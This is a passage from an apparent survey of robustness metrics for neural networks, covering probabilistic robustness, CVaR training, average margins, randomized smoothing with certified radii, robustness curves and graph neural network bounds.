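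Splitting can also help bound worst-case robustness. Certificates give a lower bound on the share of inputs that are robust, and the share for which splitting detects no failures gives an upper bound. Webb and colleagues followed an MNIST network through training with a certified defence for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. Robustness to random perturbations of up to 0.2 improved. At 0.3 it began to fall after about 20 epochs, so training against small perturbations did not reliably help with larger ones.

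### A scale from the mean loss to the maximum

The failure rate counts every perturbation equally, and robust accuracy depends only on the worst one. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two with a single parameter q. They take the q-norm of the loss over random perturbations:

( E[ loss(x + δ, y)^q ] )^(1/q)

At q = 1 this is the mean loss. As q grows, the highest losses dominate, and the norm approaches the maximum. (This q-norm applies to the loss. It has nothing to do with the norm that measures the size of δ.)

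Suppose the loss is 10 on a fraction v of the perturbations and close to zero on the rest. The q-norm is then about 10 · v^(1/q). If v is one in a million, the q-norm is 0.00001 at q = 1, 2.5 at q = 10 and 8.7 at q = 100. But even when q is large, a small enough region can have almost no effect. The pocket in the constructed example above had a probability of about 1 in 10³²⁹⁷, so at q = 1,000 its loss would be multiplied by only about 0.0005.

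Plain sampling estimates this norm badly when q is large, because it rarely hits the losses that dominate. Rice and colleagues use path sampling instead. Let z(t) be the mean of loss^t, so the quantity they want is z(q)^(1/q). The derivative of log z(t) is the average of log loss under a reweighted distribution, in which each perturbation's probability is multiplied by loss^t. Integrating from t = 0 to q, and using z(0) = 1, gives

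log of the q-norm = average of log loss, with t spread evenly from 0 to q

The algorithm raises t from 0 to q in equal steps, draws one perturbation from the reweighted distribution at each step, and returns the geometric mean of the losses. It draws the perturbations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to guide random moves. At t = 0 it draws ordinary noise, and as t increases the draws concentrate where the loss is high.

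They compared networks trained in three ways on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. Noise training adds random perturbations to the training images. Adversarial training runs an attack, here PGD, against the current network at each step and trains on the perturbed images. Lower losses are better.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
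| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Noise training is best at q = 1 and q = 10, and adversarial training is best from q = 100 onwards. Plain sampling with 500 draws would have hidden this change in ranking. At q = 1,000 it gave 0.756 for noise training and 0.761 for adversarial training, which makes the two look equally robust.

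There is still a wide gap between the estimate at q = 1,000 and the loss under PGD. Part of the gap may be real, since in 3,072 dimensions the region around the worst perturbation can be so small that even this q gives it little weight. The estimator also used only 50 draws per image, so it may have missed the highest losses. When Rice and colleagues applied the method to rotations, scaling, flips and crops, which involve only a few parameters, the estimate for an ordinary network at q = 1,000 was 4.889, while the highest losses found for each image averaged 5.625.

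The q-norm can also serve as a training objective. Rice and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with path sampling and with plain sampling, using q = 1,000 and the same number of iterations for both. The loss under PGD was 1.646 with path sampling and 3.488 with plain sampling, compared with 0.270 for adversarial training. At q = 10, path sampling did worse than plain sampling. They also tried CIFAR-10, but the number of draws needed for a reasonable estimate made training difficult.

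Robey and colleagues object that q is hard to interpret, because no value of q corresponds to a stated level of robustness. A requirement such as "at most 1% of perturbations may cause an error" is easier to understand and set.

### Ignoring a small fraction of perturbations

Robey and colleagues turn that requirement into a training objective. For each input, they take the smallest value u that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ, and average u over the data. With 100 random perturbations and ρ = 0.05, u is roughly the sixth-highest loss, so making the five highest losses larger doesn't change it.

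A quantile like this is hard to minimise by gradient descent. They replace it with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, which here is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. In the example it is the mean of the five highest losses, so it is never below u. It also has a convenient form:

CVaR = minimum over α of [ α + (1/ρ) · E[ max(loss(x + δ, y) − α, 0) ] ]

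The minimum occurs when α is the quantile u. In each training step, the algorithm first draws M random perturbations of every image and adjusts α, raising it if more than a fraction ρ of the losses are above it and lowering it otherwise. It then changes the network's weights to reduce the losses that exceed α. The objective approaches the maximum loss as ρ approaches zero, and is the mean loss at ρ = 1.

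These are the main results on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.03). The third column gives the share of all test images that keep the correct label under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
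| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The method improves probabilistic robustness substantially and costs almost no clean accuracy. It gives no protection against PGD.

It is less clear that focusing on the worst few perturbations produces the gain. The algorithm uses M = 20 draws, so at ρ = 0.01 an average of only 0.2 would fall in the tail, and most updates would have none. Robey and colleagues chose ρ by cross-validation from eight values between 0.01 and 4, and found that larger values tended to give better probabilistic robustness. They suggest that training may be unstable when ρ is small. A ρ above 1 is not a valid probability. In the algorithm, it pushes α steadily down until every loss exceeds α, and the update becomes an ordinary average over the 20 draws, which is essentially noise training with more samples.

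They also prove that probabilistic robustness can be achieved with little loss of accuracy in high dimensions. Their setting has two classes with normally distributed features, a linear classifier, and perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ₂ ball of radius ε. The gap between the best clean accuracy and the best possible accuracy under worst-case perturbations doesn't vanish as the dimension d grows. For any fixed ρ above zero, the gap shrinks as 1/√d.

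The reason is that the requirement itself becomes weak. By the √d law for a flat boundary, an input meets it once its margin exceeds about

ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d

With 3,072 features, this is 4.2% of ε for ρ = 0.01 and 8.6% of ε for ρ = 10⁻⁶. A classifier can therefore be correct on all but a millionth of the perturbations of an input and still fail under an attack that uses a tenth of the budget.

In a second theorem, Robey and colleagues construct a family of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs more training examples than ordinary learning, while probabilistically robust learning needs no more than ordinary learning does. They construct the family for a particular ρ, so the theorem proves that such problems exist but not that image classification is one of them.

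### Whether adversarial training already gives probabilistic robustness

Adversarial training targets worst-case perturbations, but it may also protect against random ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PRBench, their benchmark of 222 trained models covering seven image datasets, ten architectures and 13 training methods. They measured clean accuracy, accuracy under four kinds of attack, two forms of probabilistic robustness, training time, and the gap between training and test performance.

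Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally provides probabilistic robustness, and usually more of it than methods designed for that purpose. They propose, as a "bold hypothesis", that there may be little practical need for separate methods. Their conclusion depends on which images they use to calculate probabilistic robustness. They include only images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation.

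The table gives results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. "Passing" means keeping the correct label under at least 99% of random perturbations. The fourth column is the product of the second and third, which is the share of all test images that are classified correctly before perturbation and also pass. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct images that pass | All images that pass | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per pass through the data |
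|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 0% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 46.34% | 30 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 98.14% | 85.9% | 44.77% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 44.01% | 160 |

Zhang and colleagues introduce KL-PGD, a variant that searches for the perturbations that change the network's output probabilities the most, then trains on them with the usual loss. AT-PR is a hybrid that runs several PGD attacks per image and trains on the failure surrounded by the largest region of other failures.

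Adversarial training clearly does best on images classified correctly before perturbation. Across all images, simple noise training does best and PGD training does worst, because PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. Someone who cares only about random perturbations would choose noise training here, and it takes a tenth of the time.

Zhang and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a network that keeps returning the same wrong label is not robust in any useful sense. They criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including such images. But Robey and colleagues' measure counts only correct labels under perturbation, so a consistently misclassified image already scores zero. Leaving it out removes the penalty for the error. The restricted measure shows how stable a network's correct predictions are, but it shouldn't be the basis for choosing which network to deploy.

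Adversarial training has a larger advantage when perturbations are larger. With uniform noise of up to 0.12, four times the training budget, the network trained on uniform noise keeps 70.48% of its correct predictions, compared with 94.85% for PGD training. As a share of all images, these figures are 66% and 80%. The type of training noise matters too, because a network trained on Gaussian noise also reaches 80% and has a clean accuracy of 93.32%.

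Wang and colleagues had found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, using a measure that includes all images. Noise training gave 92.4% accuracy under random noise at the usual budget, and PGD training gave 88.1%. Under attack, accuracy was 0.2% with noise training and 40.1% with PGD training. PGD training also generalised less well, as its accuracy under attack fell from 67.3% on the training images to 40.1% on the test images.

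The loss in clean accuracy depends on the task. In Robey and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, PGD training reduced clean accuracy only from 99.37% to 99.16%. The PGD-trained network classified 98.34% of images correctly under at least 99% of perturbations, close to the 98.54% for their own method.

Some CIFAR-10 results also differ between the two studies. The share of all images that pass is 82% for PGD training in both, but for noise training it is 79% in Robey and colleagues' table and 89% in PRBench. Noise training didn't improve accuracy under noise in Robey and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that their baseline was unusually weak. PRBench's 89% for noise training is slightly above the 88.55% for probabilistically robust learning, so the more complicated method may have no advantage over well-tuned noise training.

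The CVaR network in PRBench also shows that weak attacks can overstate robustness. Its accuracy was 41.79% under ten steps of PGD, 33.45% under twenty steps and zero under AutoAttack, which found adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

Finally, the 99% threshold is imprecise for individual images. PRBench draws 100 perturbations per image, so an image passes with at most one failure. An image with a true failure rate of 3% would pass about a fifth of the time, so a pass doesn't establish that an image's failure rate is below 1%. The comparison between methods is still informative because it averages over thousands of images.

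### Tolerating rare failures

The argument for tolerating rare failures begins with systems that face no attacker. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Such a network will almost certainly fail on some inputs, and it may be too large for formal verification. Knowing that a failure exists does little to help the manufacturer decide whether to deploy the network, but a failure rate can be compared with an acceptable level of risk. Robey and colleagues add that worst-case training reduces ordinary accuracy.

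The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the system runs. Suppose a camera system processes 30 frames a second and the noise is independent from frame to frame. It would make an error about every three seconds at a failure rate of 1%, and about every nine hours at one in a million. The 1% tolerance common in these experiments is therefore far too loose for many uses, and a tighter one again requires millions of draws or a rare-event method.

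The argument also assumes that the chosen distribution resembles the real perturbations, though exact knowledge of them may not be necessary. Wang and colleagues trained an MNIST network on heavy-tailed Cauchy noise and found that it performed decently under uniform noise. They recommend training with larger perturbations than those expected in use.

An attacker breaks this assumption by looking for the perturbations that the tolerance ignores. PGD almost completely defeated Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, even though most of its predictions withstood at least 99% of random perturbations. Lowering ρ to one in a million wouldn't solve the problem, because it would still guarantee only a small margin at a flat boundary.

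Webb and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are when the adversary is effective. Their method may miss the closest counterexample if it lies in a region whose probability is zero or below the stopping threshold.

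## Why an average margin over inputs can mislead, and what to report instead

Suppose two models classify the same ten inputs correctly. Model A has a margin of 0.5 on every input. Model B has a margin of 0.1 on nine inputs and 5 on the tenth. B has the higher average margin, 0.59 against 0.5. But an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can change nine of B's predictions and none of A's, so robust accuracy is 10% for B and 100% for A.

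The margins themselves are worst-case distances. The trouble comes from averaging them across inputs.

### The average margin is an area

Imagine a plot of robust accuracy against the budget ε. A correctly classified input with margin r counts towards robust accuracy at every budget below r. Among n inputs, it therefore adds a strip of height 1/n and length r to the area under the curve. A misclassified input adds nothing. If we set r to zero for errors,

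average margin = ∫ (robust accuracy at ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ∞

A's curve stays at 100% up to 0.5 and then drops to zero, so its area is 0.5. B's curve drops to 10% at 0.1 and stays there until 5, so its area is 0.1 + 0.1 × 4.9 = 0.59.

Curves with very different shapes can have the same area under them. If B's largest margin were 4.1, both averages would be 0.5, but A would still be far ahead for budgets between 0.1 and 0.5, and B would be ahead between 0.5 and 4.1.

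The average margin gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a share s of the inputs withstands attacks of budget ε, those inputs alone contribute at least sε to the average, so s is at most the average divided by ε. An average of 0.5 therefore rules out robust accuracy above 25% at ε = 2. The average gives no lower bound above zero, because a tiny share of the inputs could account for all of it. For example, the average would also be 0.5 if one input in a thousand had a margin of 500 and the rest had margins of zero.

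To get a floor, we have to cap the margins. Replace each r with min(r, T), for some T larger than ε, and let m be the new average. Inputs that withstand the budget contribute at most T each, and the others at most ε. So

m ≤ sT + (1 − s)ε, which gives s ≥ (m − ε)/(T − ε)

With T = 0.5, A's capped average is 0.5, which gives a floor of 100% at ε = 0.2. B's capped average is 0.14, which is below ε, so it gives no guarantee. The capped averages now rank the two models correctly for this budget.

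The cap T has to be close to the budget of interest for the floor to be useful. With T = 1, A's floor falls to 37.5%. The natural limits of the data are usually too large to serve as a useful cap. For example, two MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be up to √784 = 28 apart, and with T = 28, an average margin of 1 guarantees robust accuracy of only 1.8% at ε = 0.5.

### The case for the average

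The average looks better when the alternative is the minimum margin over a dataset, which depends on a single input. Take two classes of ten points each. The first class has nine points at (1, 5) and one at (1, −1), and the second class is its mirror image, with all the signs reversed. These are two linear classifiers whose boundaries pass through the origin:

| Weights | Minimum margin | Average margin | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ε = 2 |
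|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 3.44 | 90% | 90% |

The first classifier has the largest minimum margin possible for a linear classifier, but it achieves this by moving the boundary close to all the points to accommodate one outlier per class. Many people would therefore prefer the second classifier.

For a linear classifier with weight vector w that makes no errors on two classes of equal size, the average margin is w·(μ₁ − μ₂)/(2‖w‖), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means. It is therefore largest when w points from μ₂ toward μ₁. The minimum margin, by contrast, depends only on the points nearest the boundary.

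Wu and Yu (2019) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that ordinary training favours the minimum margin at the expense of the average. They start from an earlier theorem about logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent gradually turns the weights towards the direction with the largest minimum margin.

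To see what happens to the average margin, they trained such a classifier to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST. The minimum margin kept rising towards its theoretical maximum, while the average margin dropped sharply in the first few passes through the data and kept falling even after the classifier stopped making training errors. The average margin also fell on test images. They found the same pattern in six further models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including convolutional networks. They don't claim that the conflict between minimum and average margin is inevitable, since a highly symmetric dataset would not have it.

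Their remedy is a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss, that rewards a large average margin. Margins in input space are too hard to compute for a deep network. Wu and Yu therefore measure the margin in the last layer, where the classifier is linear, and keep the earlier layers from magnifying changes:

loss(x, y) − λ · min(max(gap, 0), T) + β · Σ ‖WₗWₗᵀ − I‖²

The gap is the smallest amount by which the last layer's score for the true class exceeds another class's score, after normalising the weights. The final term pushes each layer's weight matrix Wₗ towards an orthogonal matrix, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The cap T prevents a few outliers from dominating the average, and taking the maximum with zero gives errors no reward. This average is capped like the one in the derivation above, although the caps of 5 and 10 in Wu and Yu's workshop version of *Understanding Adversarial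 Robustness* are far above the budgets they tested.

The table gives their MNIST results. The last column is the average margin divided by 2, which is the ceiling on robust accuracy at ε = 2.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 2 | Average margin | Ceiling, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, ordinary | 98.24% | 49.23% | 5.06% | 0.80 | 40% |
| One hidden layer, Lipschitz penalty only | 95.99% | 80.62% | 34.07% | 1.36 | 68% |
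| One hidden layer, full regulariser | 96.01% | 81.01% | 38.44% | 1.41 | 71% |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 99.14% | 90.48% | 87.52% | 1.01 | 51% |
| Convolutional, Lipschitz penalty only | 99.29% | 87.83% | 26.96% | 1.34 | 67% |
| Convolutional, full regulariser | 99.25% | 97.60% | 97.33% | 1.40 | 70% |

For the network with one hidden layer, most of the improvement comes from the Lipschitz penalty. The margin reward adds 0.4 percentage points at ε = 1 and 4.4 at ε = 2.

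Two rows of the convolutional results are weak evidence for the regulariser, and equally weak evidence against the average margin, because they can't be right if the averages and accuracies describe the same images. The Lipschitz penalty raises the average margin from 1.01 to 1.34 while accuracy at ε = 2 falls from 88% to 27%, but an average of 1.01 allows robust accuracy of at most 51% at that ε. The margins may be too low, since Wu and Yu estimated them from a lower bound, or PGD may have failed to find attacks that exist. In both rows, accuracy hardly changes between ε = 1 and ε = 2, which often happens when the loss has almost no gradient for the attack to follow.

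The definition of the average also matters. The longer version of the paper averages absolute distances to the boundary, so a confident error raises the score. Suppose nine inputs are correct with margin 0.5, and the tenth is wrong and lies 2 from the boundary. The absolute average is 0.65, and correcting the error so that the tenth input also has a margin of 0.5 would lower it to 0.5. The workshop version subtracts the distance for errors, so the same correction would raise the average from 0.25 to 0.5.

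Both versions report the same averages, even for a CIFAR-10 network that misclassifies half the test images. The two definitions could give the same average only if the network made almost no errors on the images used for it.

### Adjusting for the difficulty of inputs

Giraudon and colleagues object that an average margin depends on which inputs are in the test set. An unambiguous image deep inside its class's region should have a large margin, and an ambiguous one near the boundary should have a small one. A test set with more easy images therefore gives the same network a higher average. They call their alternative difficulty-aware robustness:

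R = (1/n) · Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ)/g(ℓᵢ), where g(ℓ) = −log(e^ℓ − 1)

Here ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy loss on input i, which equals −log p, where p is the network's probability for the true class. Substituting this into g gives log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the true class. The formula divides each margin by this measure of the network's confidence.

For two-class logistic regression, this makes the choice of correctly classified inputs irrelevant. Suppose the score of the earlier classifier, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, is the log-odds. The point (2, 1) has log-odds of 5 and a margin of 1, while (4, 2) has log-odds of 15 and a margin of 3. The ratio of margin to log-odds is 0.2 at both points, and at every other correctly classified point. Misclassified points contribute zero, so R is the accuracy times 0.2.

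Neural networks satisfy this relation only approximately. Giraudon and colleagues drew 100 test images at random, split them into the 50 with the lowest loss and the 50 with the highest, and computed both measures on each half. For LeNet5 on MNIST, the average margin was about 2.2 times as large on the low-loss half as on the high-loss half, while R differed by a factor of only about 1.2. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the factors were about 2.6 and 1.3. Both measures also rose with adversarial training, the average margin from 2.4 to 7.1 and R from 0.25 to 1.49.

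Giraudon and colleagues searched for each radius in these tests by trying up to 5,000 random directions at a given length and halving the length whenever one of them changed the prediction. The radii are not strict margins, because by the √d law this search overestimates the distance to a flat boundary by a factor of about 15 on CIFAR-10. If all boundaries were flat, the factor would be the same for every image and the comparison between halves could still hold, but it might not hold for true margins near curved boundaries.

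A more basic flaw is that the measure depends on confidence as well as geometry. If we multiply all the logits of the classifier above by 10, every prediction and every margin stays the same, but R falls from 0.2 to 0.02. A model with slightly larger margins everywhere could therefore score lower because it is more confident. Giraudon and colleagues require any good robustness score to rate such a model higher.

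With more than two classes, the formula can also give negative values. A correct prediction with p = 0.4 has log-odds of −0.41, so a larger margin on that input would reduce the score. R is useful for checking whether a result depends on the mix of easy and hard inputs, but it is a poor way to rank different networks.

### Randomized smoothing

The average margin has been most influential in work on randomized smoothing, a method that turns any classifier into one with certificates. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original "base" classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. Let p_A be the probability of that class under the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the first tight analysis. If p_A is above one half, no perturbation of ℓ₂ length below

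R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

changes the smoothed prediction. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.977, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

This is the earlier formula for a flat boundary, p_A = Φ(r/σ), solved for r. The theorem holds for other boundaries because a flat one is the worst case. Among all base classifiers with the same p_A, the flat boundary loses probability fastest as the input moves. After a move of length s towards it, the probability is

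Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ )

which stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The full theorem also uses p_B, the probability of the second most common class, and gives the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). As Jeong and Shin (2020) explain in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, replacing p_B with its upper limit 1 − p_A gives the simpler formula but a somewhat looser bound. Cohen and colleagues proved that the full radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from these two probabilities alone.

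Smoothing thus turns an average over noise into a worst-case guarantee. This doesn't contradict the √d gap, because the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. In the earlier pocket example, an attacker can fool the base classifier, but the pocket doesn't change the smoothed classifier's prediction because noise almost never lands there. Versions of the method also exist for graphs.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the standard procedure draws N noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound on p_A. The certificate is therefore wrong with some small probability α, usually 0.001. If all N copies agree, the bound is α^(1/N). With N = 100,000 this is 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ however robust the classifier is. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images with this many copies takes more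 than 1,500 GPU-hours. But the method works on large networks. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5.

### The case against the average certified radius

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of the certified radius R over a dataset, counting misclassified inputs as zero. Sun and colleagues found ten papers that proposed a customised model and claimed the best results. Seven of them based the claim on ACR alone and did not show better certified accuracy at every radius.

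Their first argument is a theorem. For any target M, some classifier that always returns the same class has an ACR above M, provided that N is large enough. The proof is short. Among K classes, the most common one makes up at least 1/K of the data. A classifier that always returns this class is right on all those inputs, and noise never changes its answer, so all N copies agree. Its ACR is therefore at least

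(1/K) · σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ of it grows without limit. The ACR passes M once N exceeds log α / log Φ(MK/σ). (The proof as printed has this fraction upside down, a slip that doesn't affect the theorem.)

Sun and colleagues then compare the constant classifier with a sensible one. They use two classes of equal size, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The sensible classifier has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every input, so its smoothed version makes no errors.

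| Noisy copies per input, N | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order of the two classifiers reverses twice, although neither classifier changes. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher. At the usual N = 100,000, it would score about 1.91, compared with 1.26 for the other classifier, even though it is wrong on half the inputs.

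The theorem is less worrying for ordinary benchmarks. With ten balanced classes, σ = 1 and N = 100,000, the constant classifier has an ACR of only 0.38, so it is unlikely to be mistaken for a good model. It would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ noisy copies per image to match the best CIFAR-10 result in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The two-class example is more worrying because it suggests that ACR can rank a classifier with very high confidence on some inputs above one with adequate confidence on all of them.

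That preference arises because Φ⁻¹ becomes very steep near 1, so a small increase in p_A can greatly increase the radius of an input that was already safe. With σ = 1 and N = 100,000, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from about 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on another input has about the same effect on ACR, while raising it from 0 to 0.49 has none, since the radius is zero until p_A passes one half. This steepness is separate from the general problem with averages.

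Sun and colleagues tested whether this had influenced training methods by comparing published methods with plain noise training, which they call Gaussian training. On CIFAR-10, more images had p_A near 1, and more had p_A near 0, under the published methods than under Gaussian training. The published methods were less accurate at small radii and more accurate at large ones.

They then tried to raise ACR by deliberately favouring easy images, in three ways:

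- They discarded training images whose p_A was still below 0.4 or 0.5 after 60 or 70 passes through the data.
- They showed the network images with a larger certified radius more often.
- For easy images, they replaced random noise with nearby noise of the same length that caused an error.

These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for σ = 0.5. CAT-RS was the published method with the highest ACR.

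| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues, all three changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, discarding only | 0.627 | 68.4% | 49.5% | 29.0% | 13.0% |

The combined method has the highest average certified radius (ACR) and the lowest accuracy at radius 0. At σ = 1, it reached an ACR of 0.844 after discarding 42% of the training images, compared with the best published ACR of 0.815. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best method's ACR gain over Gaussian training.

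This is strong evidence that easy inputs alone can raise the ACR. Sun and colleagues also say that the published methods consistently sacrifice performance on hard inputs. In their ablation, however, discarding hard training images raised accuracy at radius 0.5 by almost four points and barely lowered it at radius 0. Most of the loss at radius 0 appeared only with the altered noise, so neglecting hard images during training doesn't by itself explain the drop in accuracy.

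They also acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii. Somebody who needs protection at radius 1 should prefer CAT-RS to Gaussian training, but somebody who expects only small perturbations may well prefer Gaussian training. ACR is the area under the certified accuracy curve, so it doesn't show which method is better at a given radius.

### The full curve

The obvious replacement for an average is the full curve of robustness against attack budget. Göpfert and colleagues (2019) proposed plotting this curve, rather than reporting results at single budgets, in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) then showed how much results at a single budget can leave out, in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks from earlier papers under the ℓ∞ norm. The table converts their error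 rates into accuracies.

| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regulariser with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regulariser for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest budget and last among the four robust methods at the largest. All three budgets are within the range researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one budget.

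A curve can also reveal a model tuned to the test. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of some MNIST and Fashion MNIST networks changed slope near the budget used in training, possibly because training had pushed the decision boundary only just beyond that budget.

Each norm needs its own curve, since a network that is more robust than another under ℓ∞ perturbations may be less robust under ℓ₂ ones. The true curve lies between the one obtained from attacks and the one obtained from certificates, so plotting both shows how much remains unknown. Smoothing gives a different curve for each σ, and Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across all values of σ at each radius.

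### The distribution of margins or of p_A

A distribution of margins contains the same information as the curve and makes differences between inputs easier to see. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured such distributions with a complete verifier, a program that can prove either that a harmful perturbation exists or that none does. For each image, they searched a grid of 200 budgets for the largest one the verifier could prove safe.

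They tested 12 small MNIST networks on 100 training images each, leaving out any that a network misclassified. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.012, one network had a robust accuracy of 100% and another 93%. At 0.04, the first had 49% and the second 66%. Across the 12 networks, the minimum margin had no clear relation to the median margin. The second network had the highest median but a fairly low minimum.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the margins follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this could allow predictions about new inputs without verifying them all. But 100 images provide little information about the smallest margins, which matter most for security. And the margins of most of the adversarially trained networks they tested did not fit a log-normal distribution.

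The distributions leave out misclassified inputs, so they need to be read together with clean accuracy, which ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%. They are also slow to compute. With ordinary binary search, each MNIST image took almost three hours of processor time on average. For CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions.

For smoothed classifiers, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, measured with a large N. Readers can then calculate certified accuracy for their own N and α without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, N = 100 and α = 0.01 requires p_A of at least 0.81. Sun and colleagues' model reaches this on 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with a certified accuracy of 36.5% at N = 100,000.

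One model is better than another under every such setting only if it has a larger share of images with p_A above p for every p between 0.5 and 1. Often neither model meets this condition. Gaussian training was best for p between 0.5 and about 0.65 at every σ tested, and the model with the highest ACR led only at high values of p.

### Results on hard inputs

A low percentile of the margins summarizes the hard inputs in one number. In the opening example, the margin that at least 90% of inputs reach is 0.5 for model A and 0.1 for model B. Unlike the minimum, this percentile doesn't depend on a single outlier, and very large margins on other inputs can't raise it.

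Choosing one fixed set of hard inputs for every model is more difficult, because different inputs are hard for different models. Bosman and colleagues ranked images by margin for each of their 12 networks, and the average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. A set chosen with one network could therefore make another look better than it is. Percentiles avoid this problem because they use each model's own hard inputs, although a separate comparison on shared groups, such as classes or types of patient, would still show which groups the failures affect most.

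Finding the hard inputs by attacking every image is slow. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gap between the two highest logits, which takes only one run of the network to compute, could identify them instead. They estimated the margins of all 10,000 test images for a range of robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, using an attack that looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. In most of these networks, images with small gaps also tended to have small margins, with rank correlations of up to 0.86.

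The gap can only rank inputs within one network, because it depends on the scale of the logits. For two of the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was much weaker, and the gap missed many vulnerable images unless it also flagged many safe ones. Ngnawé and colleagues' shortcut therefore needs to be checked against real attacks on a sample of images before anyone relies on it for a new network.

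## Deriving the bound on expected robustness for a graph neural network

Margins and certificates for images concern one input and one prediction. A graph convolutional network (GCN) returns a prediction for every node, so a bound has to account for the effect of a change at one node on every node it can reach. Abbahaddou and colleagues prove such a bound for feature attacks and use it to derive an upper limit on expected vulnerability.

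### Who can alter node features

In many graphs, people write the features of their own nodes, as authors do in a citation network. Each person can edit only one node, but somebody who breaks into the database could change many at once.

Abbahaddou and Ennadir (2024), in *Theoretically Upper-Bounding the Expected Adversarial Robustness of GNNs*, sort attacks by what the attacker edits (edges, features, or the set of nodes) and by how much the attacker knows about the model (everything in a white-box attack, nothing in a black-box attack). The derivation below bounds the effect of every change within the budget, so it needs no assumption about what the attacker knows.

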